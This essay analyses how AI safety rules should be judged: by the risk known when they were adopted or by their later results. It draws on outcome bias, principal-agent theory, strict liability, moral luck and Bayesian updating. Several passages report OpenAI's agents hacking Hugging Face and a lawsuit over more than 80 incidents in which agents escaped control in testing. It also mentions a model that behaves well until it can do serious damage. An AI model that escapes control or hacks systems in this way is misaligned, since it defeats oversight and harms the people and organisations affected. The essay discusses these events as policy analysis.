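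Some evidence suggests that officials protect themselves in this way. Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018), in *C. Y. A*, surveyed 950 managers in a large German public administration about "defensive" decisions, in which a manager knowingly passes over the best option for the organisation to avoid personal trouble later. On average, the managers said that 2.5 of their ten most important decisions in the past year had a defensive component. About 80% admitted to at least one, and 17% to five or more. According to the researchers, a major cause is that teams respond to failure by looking for someone to blame. The survey can't firmly establish this, because the managers reported both their decisions and their team's habits. People also probably under-report defensive decisions.

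Financial regulation seems to show both distortions on a larger scale. The economist Joshua Aizenman describes a paradox in which the better a financial regulator performs, the less demand there is for its services. Coffee traces a "Regulatory Sine Curve" back to the South Sea Bubble of 1720, in which governments pass dramatic new laws after each crisis and slowly retreat once the public loses interest. Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010 in response to the 2008 crisis, but from 2012 almost all changes to American financial regulation loosened it. The parts of the act that the government later rolled back included stress tests for banks, which Coffee suggests may have been its most useful part. He also accepts that rushed laws can go too far, as when the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 led to checks on internal controls that were too expensive for smaller companies.

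Coffee's main explanation, however, is lobbying. Banks are organised and keep lobbying after a large, scattered public has lost interest. Europe also had quiet years after 2008 but did not retreat from regulation in the same way, which he tentatively attributes to a fragmented political system that is harder for lobbyists to win over. Outcome bias alone would not explain that difference. Coffee also argues that only an enraged majority can overcome the financial industry's resistance. If the same is true of the AI industry, the months after a disaster could be the only time a sound rule can pass, and an official who waited for calm might get no rule at all.

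After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, US House members proposed letting the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, July 2026). In September, a Democrat and a Republican in Congress introduced a bill to set security standards for AI agents, according to *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents* (Sabin, 2026). *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse) describes proposals from both parties amid growing concern that developers could lose control of their models.

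The timing doesn't make these bills excessive. The hack was evidence of what AI agents can do, so it was reasonable to raise the estimated risk somewhat. Each bill is sound by the ex ante standard if legislators can now expect it to reduce risk enough to outweigh its drawbacks, regardless of public anger about the hack.

### Rare harms and frequent ones

The National Academies illustrate the standard with poker. The right play is the one with the best chance of winning, even if that chance is only 51%, so a good player will often play correctly and lose. Poker players use "resulting" as a critical term for judging a play by how the hand turned out.

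Over enough hands, though, results do reveal good play. Someone who wins 51% of even bets can expect 51 wins in 100, but luck typically moves the total by about five, so the advantage is too small to notice. In 10,000 bets, the same player can expect 5,100 wins and luck typically moves the total by only about 50, so the 100 wins above half stand out fairly clearly.

A rule against a frequent harm is like a long series of bets. If a rule cuts cases of AI-assisted fraud from 2,000 a year to 1,000, a year or two of figures should show most of what we need to know, provided little else changed. Judging the rule by its average results will then usually give the same answer as judging it by the risk known at adoption, and counting cases is easier than estimating probabilities.

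Without the catastrophe rule, a catastrophe happens every 50 years on average, and with it, every 100. Telling these rates apart would take centuries, and AI systems change too much in a single year for the rates to stay fixed. The harm is also far more severe than in poker. A player can lose thousands of hands while learning the odds, but no country would want to live through 20 catastrophes to find out whether its rule had been worth adopting.

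The case for judging a rule by the risk known at adoption is strongest for rare and severe harms, but these are also the hardest to estimate. HSE notes that uncertainties are generally greatest for events that are unlikely but have severe consequences. It also says that businesses rarely need explicit risk evaluations for everyday hazards, because they can follow established good practice. They do need them where no such practice exists, which is presumably true of many dangers of advanced AI.

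### Can the standard excuse anything?

The main objection is that sponsors of a rule can use the ex ante standard to defend it whatever happens. If five years pass without a catastrophe, they can say that the rule worked, and if one occurs, they can say that the rule halved the risk and the state was unlucky. Sponsors of the useless rule, which left the yearly chance at 2%, can say the same. Even after a second catastrophe, they can claim that AI became more dangerous than anyone expected and that there would have been four catastrophes without the rule.

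This objection is partly mistaken. The principle that we should judge a decision by what the decision maker could have known isn't a forecast, so it's not a flaw that events can't refute it. Crime statistics can't refute the presumption of innocence either. But events should be able to count against the estimates, and they can't if sponsors can choose the 2% and the 1% after learning what happened.

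The argument from incentives also counts against the ex ante standard here. If voters grade officials by estimated risk reduction, officials have a reason to exaggerate it. When a rule lowers a risk from 2% to 1%, they can double its apparent benefit without penalty by claiming that the risk would otherwise have been 3%. Voters would then have good reason to check the officials' claims against results, as Baron and Hershey accept.

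The usual reply is that officials must fix and date their estimates before the results come in, much as Asquith required the mine owner to make the calculation before the accident. Sponsors who wrote down 2% and 1% on the day of the vote can't later claim they meant 4% and 2%. They would also have to give their evidence, so critics could challenge the useless rule without waiting for a catastrophe. For example, a test showing that the required audits miss the main danger would undermine the 1% estimate.

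This stops sponsors from rewriting their estimates, but it doesn't make the estimates right. Two honest panels could look at the same evidence and put the yearly risk at 2% and at 0.02%. Halving the risk of a $1 billion catastrophe is worth $10 million a year on the first estimate and $100,000 on the second, so a rule that costs $6 million is worthwhile only on the first. Dating both estimates doesn't settle which panel is right. A cautious panel might write down the whole range from 0.02% to 2%, which would be honest but would fit almost anything that happened over the next ten years.

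Recording a risk estimate when a rule is adopted doesn't settle arguments about the baseline, because nobody observes the world without the rule. After a catastrophe, sponsors may say that AI became more dangerous after the vote, and they could be right. If they recorded a 1% risk and the catastrophe comes in the third year, they can also call it bad luck, whether or not the estimate was right when they made it.

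## The case for judging a rule by its results

The ex ante standard relies on estimates, and the people who write them often have a stake in whether the rule passes. In *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, the economist Bengt Holmström (2016) describes a similar problem from his first job, at the Finnish conglomerate Ahlstrom. The company had built a large computer model to plan investment across its 20 to 30 factories, and he had to collect the data. The factory managers wanted to know which numbers would get their plans funded. He came to doubt the data and suggested giving up the project.

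AI developers and safety campaigners both have reason to skew their risk estimates. A voter can't easily check whether the yearly chance of a catastrophe was 2% or 0.02%, but can see whether one happened, because 50 deaths are hard to hide. People who want to judge rules by results can accept that luck affects the results and still prefer a noisy measure that neither side controls to a precise one from an interested party.

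### Hidden effort

Economists study a general version of this problem, in which a "principal" relies on an "agent" whose effort the principal can't see. Suppose a state hires an auditor to look for serious faults in AI models. A careful audit costs the auditor $30,000 more than a careless one, and the state can't tell which it got. In 10% of careful audits and 40% of careless ones, the auditor misses a fault that comes to light within a year.

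If the state pays a flat fee, the auditor saves $30,000 by being careless. If the state also pays a $110,000 bonus whenever no one later finds a fault the audit missed, being careful raises the auditor's chance of earning the bonus from 60% to 90%. That adds $33,000 to the expected bonus, so the auditor does better by being careful.

In Holmström's model, how far pay should depart from a flat wage depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a result is if the agent worked hard than if the agent didn't. Under his informativeness principle, which Steven Shavell also published in 1979, a further fact belongs in the contract if and only if it carries information about what the agent did beyond what the contract already uses. Holmström's *Moral hazard and observability* (1979) shows that such information can help both principal and agent, however imperfect it is. By this reasoning,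 luck's role in a result is not a reason to ignore the result.

The principle also implies that some results shouldn't count. In Holmström's example of insurance against break-ins, if precautions affect whether thieves get in but not how much damage they do, the insurer should charge a fixed deductible after any break-in and cover the rest. Likewise, if careful auditing only affects whether a fault gets through, an auditor whose missed fault hurts 500 people should lose no more than one whose missed fault hurts five. Auditors should also be compared with one another, because if a new kind of attack breaks every model in the same month, including those that other auditors passed, the failure is weak evidence against any one auditor.

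If the state could watch the whole audit, the result would tell it nothing more about the auditor's effort, so it should base the auditor's pay only on the care taken. The principle therefore supports judging officials by results only to the extent that their effort and knowledge are hidden.

Under this contract, the state knows that the bonus makes care worthwhile, so it can be confident that the auditor was careful even when the audit misses a fault. Holmström points out that the principal in the model has nothing left to infer by the time the result arrives. The state still withholds the bonus after a missed fault, because auditors who expected forgiveness would have no reason to take care. One careful audit in ten therefore goes unrewarded. Withholding pay can be a good policy without implying that the auditor did anything wrong.

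This argument applies better to auditors and officials, who can hide how much effort they make, than to the rule itself. It also works badly when results come late. Holmström recommends tying pay to delayed information, for example by making executives wait longer before they can sell their stock options. Voters have no similar way to hold an official accountable if the official left office five years before the catastrophe.

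### Strict liability

Strict liability makes a party pay for harm it causes, however careful it was. In the English case *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), water from a mill owner's new reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine. The House of Lords held the mill owner liable although he had not been negligent himself. American courts apply strict liability to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting.

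Under strict liability, the developer that can spend $6 million a year to cut the yearly chance of a $1 billion accident from 2% to 1% has a reason to do so, because the precaution lowers the compensation it can expect to pay from $20 million a year to $10 million. The developer, which probably knows more about its models than anyone else, has to estimate those probabilities with its own money at stake, and no court has to work them out.

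Strict liability also affects whether a company takes up a dangerous activity at all. Suppose the product earns $8 million a year after the cost of the precaution. Under negligence law, a developer that takes the precaution owes nothing if the accident happens anyway, so it will release the product. But the remaining risk costs other people $10 million a year on average. Strict liability makes the developer bear that cost, so the product is no longer worth releasing. Many people also find it fair that whoever profits from a risk, rather than the victims, should pay for the harm.

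None of this implies that the developer acted wrongly. If it took the precaution and the accident still happened, it would owe $1 billion for conduct that is reasonable under the Hand formula. Criminal convictions, by contrast, do express blame, and Kneer and Skoczeń note in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias* that Western criminal law has a "deep distaste" for strict liability. A legislature could, without contradiction, make AI developers pay for all the harm they cause while judging their conduct, and its own rules, by the risk known beforehand.

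Strict liability works less well for the largest harms, because a company can't pay more than it has. A developer with $300 million in assets would lose at most $300 million in the accident, so the precaution would save it only $3 million a year in expected compensation. It would therefore skip a precaution worth $10 million to society. The state could require insurance for the full $1 billion, but then an insurer would have to estimate the risk to set a premium, which is the problem strict liability was supposed to avoid.

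### Moral luck

Strict liability leaves open whether someone who causes harm deserves more blame than an equally careless person who doesn't. Philosophers discuss this as a question of moral luck, a phrase Bernard Williams said he expected to sound like an oxymoron. He and Thomas Nagel made the topic famous in a pair of articles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) says moral luck occurs when we can correctly judge a person morally even though a significant part of what we judge depends on things outside that person's control.

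Nagel's *Moral Luck* (1979) begins with Immanuel Kant's view that a good will keeps its full worth even if it achieves nothing, and would still "sparkle like a jewel". Nagel contrasts this with how we treat a truck driver who has neglected to have his brakes checked and runs over a child. Most of us would blame him far more than an equally negligent driver who happened to meet no child, although only chance separates the two.

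Williams's main example is a fictionalised Paul Gauguin, who abandons his family to become a painter without knowing whether he will succeed. Williams suggests that only success can justify the choice. A government that repealed an AI safety rule to speed up medical research would be taking a similar risk. On Williams's view, whether the repeal was justified could depend partly on whether the research produced cures.

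Some philosophers reply that results only change what we know. Nobody investigates the driver who gets home, and if we knew everything about both drivers, we would blame them equally. Others say that the driver who kills someone is to blame for more things, a death as well as bad brakes, but is no more blameworthy. A third reply draws on Williams's own idea of "agent-regret". Even a faultless person who causes a death should feel and do things that a bystander need not, such as apologising to the family. We may be mistaking this burden for extra guilt.

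Defenders of moral luck answer that excluding luck would leave very little to judge. Nagel argues that luck also affects the situations people face and the characters they have. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that every factor behind our actions is subject to luck. Someone who refuses to blame the unlucky driver more than the lucky one may therefore have trouble explaining why we should blame anyone.

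The intuition behind the puzzle may be weaker than philosophers assumed. In one of Kneer and Skoczeń's ten experiments, 169 people read about a farmer who houses fruit pickers beside a river that flooded two years earlier. After a season of flood precautions and no flood, she spends the money on new kitchens instead. About half the participants read that the river stayed low, and the others read that a flood killed a worker and two children. The second group thought a flood had been more likely and judged the farmer more negligent and blameworthy. Once the researchers accounted for how foreseeable the flood and how negligent the farmer seemed, whether it flooded had no significant further effect on blame. The extra blame therefore seems to come largely from hindsight bias.

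The researchers also cite earlier work in which the vast majority of people who read about a lucky and an unlucky driver side by side judged them the same way. Participants in the 2023 bypass replication tended to say that outcomes should count, but each of them saw only one version of the case, and some might have answered differently after comparing two.

For punishment, however, perceived probability and negligence explained only about a third of the flood's effect on how much people thought the farmer deserved. Many people apparently want punishment to reflect the harm itself. Even if they are right, that is a view about what people deserve. Officials might deserve more blame after a catastrophe without their rule having been a worse bet when they adopted it.

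### Retrospective review

Governments also judge rules by their results. In a retrospective review, an agency returns to a rule after some years and works out what it actually cost and achieved. In 2011, President Barack Obama ordered US agencies to plan periodic reviews of their significant rules.

The third brake light shows how a rule can be judged by its results. The United States required one on new cars from the 1986 model year, and its road safety agency later compared how often cars with and without the light were hit from behind. In 1998 the agency reported that the light prevented about 4% of these collisions in the long run. That was far less than early trials had suggested, but still easily worth the price of a cheap lamp. The agency's study settled whether the rule was worthwhile better than any estimate made in advance could have.

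Road safety suits this method because the harm is frequent. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year, and chance typically moves the total by around 200. A rule that prevents 5% of the deaths saves 2,000 people, far more than chance would explain. The economy and the weather can also move the total, so reviewers need a comparison group, such as older cars on the same roads.

A similar review could work for AI-assisted fraud, but a rule against catastrophes would be much harder to review. Suitable comparison groups are scarce because developers usually release the same model everywhere. If the Illinois audits make a model safer, people in Ohio are safer too, and comparing the two states would make the audits look useless.

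The review would also measure costs better than benefits. After five years without a catastrophe, an agency could calculate the example rule's cost almost exactly, but it could not show that the rule had prevented one. If it counted only measured benefits, it would recommend repeal whether the rule was sound or useless.

### Rewarding results and rewarding process

Psychologists have tested whether people make better judgments when they must answer for their results ("outcome accountability") or for how they made their decisions ("process accountability"). Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, report that laboratory experiments mostly favoured process accountability. People who had to explain their reasoning searched for information more thoroughly and were less inclined to keep putting money into failing projects. One explanation is that people who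 must answer for results become anxious but get no guidance on how to do better.

Patil and colleagues doubt that these findings apply to real organisations. In most of the experiments, participants didn't know what their evaluators considered good reasoning, so they had to think of something they could defend to anyone. Employees usually know the approved procedure, and following it protects them even when it is poor. At worst, people only pretend to follow good practice, which critics of process accountability call "cosmetic compliance". An AI developer that filled in every required risk assessment without changing any release decision would be an example.

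*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) reports the most relevant experiment, which followed 1,850 people through a ten-month forecasting tournament. Participants gave probabilities for up to 137 events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. The researchers gave everyone the same training in good forecasting practice, then randomly assigned them to be held accountable for their accuracy, their process or both equally.

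Half of the process score came from other forecasters' ratings of a participant's written explanations. The other half came from habits that had been associated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often and citing sources. The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which runs from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst). A forecaster who gives a 75% chance to an event that then happens scores 0.125.

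| What people answered for | Brier score of the group's average forecast | How often an explanation led a reader to update a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Process | 0.330 | 10.6% |
| Both equally | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Accuracy | 0.277 | 8.2% |

Forecasters held accountable for accuracy made the best forecasts, and their lead grew during the tournament. Those held accountable for process followed the guidelines more diligently but did worse. The guidelines don't seem to be at fault, since forecasters who reported using them were more accurate in every group. Participants didn't know the exact scoring formula, so deliberate gaming probably explains little of the gap. Chang and colleagues had predicted this result because they expected people who must conform to standard practice to experiment less and so learn less. The gap was smaller between individual forecasters than between group averages, and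 it was not significant on one of the two measures of individual accuracy.

Process accountability did help people learn from each other (last column). The group held accountable for both process and outcomes came close to the best on each measure, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to judge officials by both. But Patil and colleagues warn that people with two competing goals often neglect one of them.

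Smaller studies suggest that the best system depends on the task:

- Patil, Tetlock and Mellers (2017), in *Accountability Systems and Group Norms*, found that process accountability led people to stick too closely to the rules in a prediction task, while outcome accountability led them to stray too far.
- De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, found that process accountability consistently improved simple judgments, but its advantage did not extend to more complex ones.
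- Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017), in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, had people estimate how poisonous imaginary bugs were. Having to explain some of their answers made them less confident in those answers but no more or less accurate.
- *Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes* (2022) reports that professional regulators recalled information more accurately when they felt accountable, and were not swayed by the order in which they received it.

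The tournament is the best evidence for judging people by results, but its conditions suited that approach. Participants received a result about three times a month and were scored on many questions, which averaged out luck. Chang and colleagues say it is an open question whether their findings would hold with fewer chances to learn. The tournament supports scoring officials on many forecasts much more strongly than it supports blaming them for a single disaster.

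Tetlock and Mellers (2011) draw a similar distinction in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*. Intelligence agencies have to predict events that may be unpredictable, and they are blamed for both false alarms and missed threats. Tetlock and Mellers argue that this encourages symbolic gestures over real reform, and they want accuracy measures that both political parties would trust.

Results are also easier to fake than supporters of judging by results suggest, at least when the people being judged produce the figures. Holmström describes how managers at the bank Wells Fargo, under pressure to meet sales targets, opened accounts without their customers' knowledge. In Atlanta, where schools faced pressure over test results, investigators found cheating at 44 of 56 schools. Nobody could conceal a catastrophe this way, but a developer could quietly classify a serious incident as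 a minor one. If a state judged its AI rule by the number of incidents that developers reported, both the state and the developers would benefit from fewer reports.

Rewarding visible results can also draw effort away from safety. Holmström thinks this probably contributed to the BP oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, because BP was pushing its exploration arm to be more aggressive. Successful exploration is easy to measure, while a slight delay in repairing a backup system may seem to carry almost no risk. His model suggests weakening rewards for work that is easy to measure. For an AI developer, that could mean smaller bonuses for releasing models quickly.

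Which system people prefer also depends on whom they trust. Patil and colleagues describe a study in which liberal American managers tended to want companies judged by results on equal opportunity, while conservative managers wanted the same for public school teachers. Both sides called for stricter judgment by results when they learned that people they distrusted had faked the figures, but blamed the system when people they trusted had cheated. AI policy could easily divide people in the same way, with some demanding results from developers and others from regulators.

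### Catastrophes that have not happened

Judging by results is least useful for rules meant to prevent catastrophes. A legislature deciding whether to keep such a rule will usually have no results to judge by, so someone who insists on results has to either suspend judgment or credit the rule for the years without a catastrophe.

Waiting for a catastrophe before adopting a rule would be worse. The example rule prevents half of all catastrophes, so there is an even chance that it would have prevented the one that persuaded the legislature to adopt it. If AI caused a disaster that ended civilisation, nobody would be left to review the rules.

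Supporters of judging by results can answer that smaller harms come before catastrophes. The hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents killed nobody but gave legislators a real event to learn from. A rule that reduced such incidents would have a record to judge within a few years. But that record would show that the rule prevents catastrophes only if the same failures cause both. A rule could sharply reduce everyday misuse of AI and do nothing about a model that behaves well until it has the chance to do serious damage.

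## How much a quiet period or a disaster proves about a rule

A rule can be judged by the risk known when it was adopted or by its results. A middle position treats a result as evidence about how large the risk was beforehand and gives it as much weight as that evidence warrants. Someone who holds this view can deny that bad luck makes a decision worse and still think less of a rule after a catastrophe, because catastrophes are more common under useless rules than under sound ones.

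Four years after their experiments on outcome bias, Hershey and Baron (1992) asked in *Judgment by outcomes* when such judgment is justified. According to a reply by Lipshitz (1995), also titled *Judgment by Outcomes*, they criticised other research for failing to show that judging by outcomes is a bias. Lipshitz objected that their criticism rests on a probabilistic version of a fallacy called affirming the consequent. In the ordinary version, someone argues that bad decisions lead to bad results, this result was bad, and so the decision was bad. It is not a fallacy to conclude that the decision is more likely to have been bad than we thought before, but it is a mistake to conclude that it was likely bad without checking the numbers.

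The legal scholar Maggie Wittlin defends a similar position for courts in *Hindsight Evidence*. She argues that a result supports one side's account of a case to the extent that the result was more likely under that account than under the other side's.

### Five quiet years and one catastrophe

The likelihood ratio, which helps determine an agent's pay in Holmström's model, also measures how strongly a result supports one hypothesis over another. Under Bayes's rule, we update a belief by multiplying our starting odds by this ratio. Wittlin gives the example of a juror who thinks there is a 25% chance that a defendant committed a murder, or odds of 1 to 3. A witness then gives testimony that is six times as likely if the defendant is guilty. The odds become 6 to 3, so the juror should put the chance of guilt at two-thirds.

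The example rule might work, in which case the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1%, or it might be useless, in which case the chance is 2%. Five quiet years have a 95.1% chance if the rule works and a 90.4% chance if it doesn't, a ratio of only 1.05 to 1. Someone who was 50% confident that the rule works should therefore move to about 51%. A catastrophe in a given year is twice as likely if the rule is useless, so it should move the same person from 50% to 33%.

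A catastrophe is therefore much stronger evidence than a quiet year, and it would take about 68 quiet years to offset one. This difference is fair, because a quiet year is likely under either hypothesis and so provides very little evidence. Quiet alone would have to last about 227 years to favour the rule by 10 to 1.

Even a catastrophe is fairly weak evidence for someone with good reasons to believe in the rule. A legislature that was 90% sure that the rule works should be 82% sure after one catastrophe, 69% sure after a second and 53% sure after a third. Suppose the rule costs $6 million a year and, if it works, prevents $10 million a year in expected losses. It is then worth keeping as long as the chance that it works is above 60%, so the legislature should keep it until the third catastrophe. (This treats the 2% baseline as known, which it wouldn't be in practice.)

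### When a result proves more

Results count for more when the two hypotheses are further apart.

| Yearly risk if the rule works | Yearly risk if it is useless | Five quiet years favour "works" by | Quiet years needed for 10 to 1 | One catastrophe favours "useless" by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 1.05 to 1 | 227 | 2 to 1 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 1.10 to 1 | 120 | 20 to 1 |
| 1% | 20% | 2.9 to 1 | 11 | 20 to 1 |
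| 0.1% | 20% | 3.0 to 1 | 10 | 200 to 1 |

The second row shows that a much better rule would be hardly any easier to confirm from quiet years. Even a perfect rule, which removed the whole 2% risk, would need about 114 quiet years to reach 10 to 1. How much a quiet period can prove depends mainly on how dangerous the world would be without the rule. A quiet decade is good evidence that the rule helped if experts agree that a catastrophe would otherwise come every five years or so, but if they think it would come every 50 years, we should expect a quiet decade anyway.

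A catastrophe, by contrast, is strong evidence against a rule that was supposed to be nearly perfect. Pelled's preliminary draft, *Tort Liability, Court Errors and Rational Hindsight Bias*, makes this point about companies. In one example, an oil refinery has exploded, and the other evidence at trial suggests a 90% chance that its owner took proper care. An explosion had a 0.1% chance with proper care and a 20% chance without it. That makes the explosion 200 times as likely if the owner was careless, so the court should now be 96% sure that the owner was careless. If proper care had only halved the chance of an explosion, the court should be just 18% sure.

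Sponsors can make an AI rule easier to pass by promising that it will nearly eliminate the danger, but a single catastrophe would then discredit it. A rule honestly described as halving the risk should keep much of its reputation after the same catastrophe.

### Why the cause matters

The 2 to 1 figure applies to someone who knows only that a catastrophe happened. An investigation can make the catastrophe much stronger evidence about the rule, or no evidence at all.

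Suppose the rule requires audits of AI models. Of the 2% baseline risk, 1.2 percentage points come from faults that the audits look for, and 0.8 points come from dangers they don't cover, such as model theft. If the audits work, they cut the 1.2 points to 0.2 and leave the 0.8 unchanged, so the total risk falls to 1%.

| What investigators find | Yearly chance if the audits work | Yearly chance if they are useless | The finding favours "useless" by | A 50% belief in the audits becomes |
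|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fault of the kind auditors look for, in a model that passed | 0.2% | 1.2% | 6 to 1 | 14% |
| A danger outside the audits' scope | 0.8% | 0.8% | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Nothing about the cause | 1.0% | 2.0% | 2 to 1 | 33% |

If thieves stole the model, the catastrophe should not change our opinion of the audits, though it may still show that the legislature needs a second rule.

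A developer may also have evaded the audit, for example by giving the auditor a different model from the one it released. Such a developer is equally likely to cause a catastrophe whether or not honest audits work, so the catastrophe isn't evidence of whether they work. It does count against the rule as a whole if the legislature assumed that everyone would comply, though tougher enforcement seems a better response than repeal. Alternatively, the auditor may have reported the fault and the developer released the model anyway. In that case the audit worked, and the rule failed because it let the developer ignore the warning.

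The type of accident can be better evidence of carelessness than its size. Wittlin compares a patient who has discomfort because surgeons left a sponge in the abdomen with one who dies of a heart attack after surgery. The death is far worse, but the sponge is much stronger evidence, because heart attacks also follow careful operations. Size matters only when carelessness makes large losses especially likely. When a client asks for a safe investment, any adviser might choose one that loses 2% of its value, but a 99% loss is hard to explain without negligence or fraud.

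### Facts and value judgments

American federal courts treat evidence as relevant if it makes a fact that matters to the case more or less probable, which means its likelihood ratio must differ from one. Wittlin argues that results often pass this test, but only when they bear on a fact. They can't help with the value judgment that remains once the facts are known.

Her example is a father who manages his children's money and bets half of it on black at roulette. Everyone knows he had a 52.6% chance of losing, so the result doesn't help us judge whether a parent should take that risk. Results are equally unhelpful when someone has to weigh costs against known odds. If one treatment costs $1 million and has a 25% chance of saving a patient, and another costs $50,000 and has a 15% chance, we can't tell which was the better choice from whether the patient survived.

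People often confuse two disputes about an AI rule. Some critics say the rule lowered the risk by less than its sponsors claimed, and a catastrophe is some evidence for that. Others accept that it lowered the risk from 2% to 1% but say this wasn't worth $6 million a year. A catastrophe matters to their argument only if it shows that the harm is larger or smaller than people had thought.

Results are weaker evidence about whether officials were careful than about whether their estimates were right. Wittlin explains that a bad result counts against someone's assessment of a risk only if the result suggests that the assessment was wrong and being wrong suggests that it was unreasonable. Suppose careful officials who estimate a 1% risk are right 80% of the time, careless ones are right half the time, and the true risk is 2% whenever they are wrong. The yearly chance of a catastrophe is then 1.2%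 after a careful estimate and 1.5% after a careless one. A catastrophe is therefore twice as likely if the estimate was wrong, but only 1.25 times as likely if the officials were careless. If there was an even chance beforehand that they were careless, a catastrophe should raise it to 56%, which is weak grounds for dismissing them.

### A police shooting and missing information

Wittlin's main example is *Sherrod v. Berry*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1988. Officer Berry stopped a car shortly after a nearby robbery because he recognised the passenger, who matched the description of the robber. He had to order the two men three times to raise their hands. He then shot and killed the driver, Ronald Sherrod, and later testified that Sherrod had made a "quick movement" into his coat, as if reaching for a weapon. The jury heard that a search of Sherrod's body had found no weapon,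 and it awarded his father more than $1.6 million.

The appeals court voted eight to three to order a new trial. The majority held that the absence of a weapon was irrelevant, because jurors should not know more than Berry did when he fired. Judge Cummings, dissenting, thought it could help jurors work out how Sherrod had moved and whether to believe Berry's account.

Wittlin sides with the dissent. An unarmed man is less likely than an armed one to move as if he were drawing a gun, so the missing weapon makes Berry's account less probable. She also notes that for more than a century, when private citizens have claimed to have killed in self-defence, courts have let juries hear that the victim was unarmed.

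Both sides agreed that the jury should judge Berry by what he could see at the time, but they disagreed about whether the result could help the jury work out what he saw. The majority's argument would be sound if the jury already knew exactly what Berry saw. If there were a clear video of the shooting, for instance, the absence of a weapon might add little. But the main witness was Berry himself, who was on trial and had an obvious reason to describe the movement as threatening.

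Officials who use confidential tests to approve an AI model are in a position similar to Berry's. If they had published the tests beforehand, a catastrophe would add little or nothing to what the public knew about their decision, though it could still show that the tests were poor at detecting danger.

### Inferring negligence from the accident itself

Occasionally a result is such strong evidence of negligence that a court needs little else. Under the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* (Latin for "the thing speaks for itself"), a jury may infer negligence from a kind of accident that ordinarily happens only when someone has been negligent. The doctrine dates from *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), an English case in which a barrel of flour fell from a shop window onto a man in the street. He could not show what had gone wrong inside, but barrels rarely fall out of windows when people handle them properly.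 Courts have since applied the doctrine to surgical sponges left in patients, cars that run off empty roads and livestock that escape onto public streets.

Wittlin explains the doctrine as a case of a very high likelihood ratio. The inference from accident to negligence also depends on how common negligence is. If only one company in 1,000 is negligent, an accident that is 200 times as likely at a negligent company as at a careful one leaves only a 17% chance that the company was negligent.

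The doctrine also served to bring out evidence. Injured people in the 19th century had no way to make defendants hand it over, but putting the burden on defendants encouraged them to produce it. Wittlin thinks that admitting results as evidence can still "smoke out" better evidence. AI developers hold the logs that would show why a model failed. If courts or legislatures inferred carelessness whenever a developer kept its logs secret after a serious accident, careful developers would have a strong reason to publish theirs.

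Still, few AI accidents are as easy to interpret as a falling barrel. A developer that mistakenly left a dangerous model on a public server would have little defence. But nobody has enough experience with autonomous AI agents to know how often they escape from carefully designed tests.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack partly depends on how much the hack proves about OpenAI's security practices. The state says that those practices were poor and made the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). OpenAI replies that the case targets a problem faced by "every major AI lab" (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). If careful developers lose control of agents about as often as careless ones, the hack is weak evidence that OpenAI was careless. But a whole industry can be careless at once,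 so the reply helps OpenAI only if the other developers are careful.

The state relies on more than the hack. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint says that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. Eighty incidents are much better evidence of a pattern than one. To calculate a likelihood ratio from them, though, a court would also need to know how many tests OpenAI ran and how often other developers had such incidents. Any incidents before July may be most useful as evidence of what OpenAI already knew, because they would make the hack easier to foresee without hindsight.

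### A worse rule or a worse hazard?

If OpenAI is right that every major developer has this problem, the hack is mainly evidence that AI agents are more dangerous than people thought, which would make rules about them more valuable. Likewise, a catastrophe can be evidence both that the rule doesn't work and that the baseline risk was higher than the legislature believed.

Suppose a legislature thinks there is a 90% chance that the baseline is 2% a year and a 10% chance that it is 10%. Separately, it thinks there is an even chance that the rule halves the risk, whatever the baseline is, and an even chance that the rule does nothing. Bayes's rule then gives these figures:

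| | At adoption | After five quiet years | After a catastrophe in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the rule works | 50% | 52% | 33% |
| Chance that the baseline is 10% | 10% | 8% | 36% |
| Expected risk reduction, in percentage points a year | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.81 |

After the catastrophe, the legislature should have less confidence that the rule works but should expect more benefit from keeping it. If a catastrophe costs $1 billion, the expected benefit rises from $7.0 million to $8.1 million a year. A rule that costs $7.5 million a year would now be worth keeping, even though it would not have been worth adopting. Five quiet years make it slightly more likely that the rule works, but they also suggest that there was less danger to prevent, so the rule's expected benefit falls slightly.

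With other starting beliefs, the catastrophe could reduce the rule's expected benefit. If the legislature were certain that the baseline was 2%, the expected reduction would fall from 0.50 to 0.33 points. In this example, the benefit rises if the catastrophe increases the estimated baseline by more than half. Such an increase is plausible for advanced AI, because estimates of its risks are so uncertain that one catastrophe could change them a great deal, but less plausible for road accidents, where the baseline is well known from decades of data.

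### Do people give results the right weight?

The middle position seems right in principle, but it doesn't follow that people who are free to consider results will weigh them properly.

When participants in the bypass and roulette experiments knew the odds, the result had a likelihood ratio of one, so it should not have changed their ratings, but it did. Basketball coaches made a similar error when they treated a one-point loss as much more informative than a one-point win. A legislator whose confidence in the example rule drops from 50% to 10% after one catastrophe has treated it as 9 to 1 evidence instead of 2 to 1. If the legislator's confidence instead rises from 50% to 80% after five quiet years, it has risen as much as it should after about 137.

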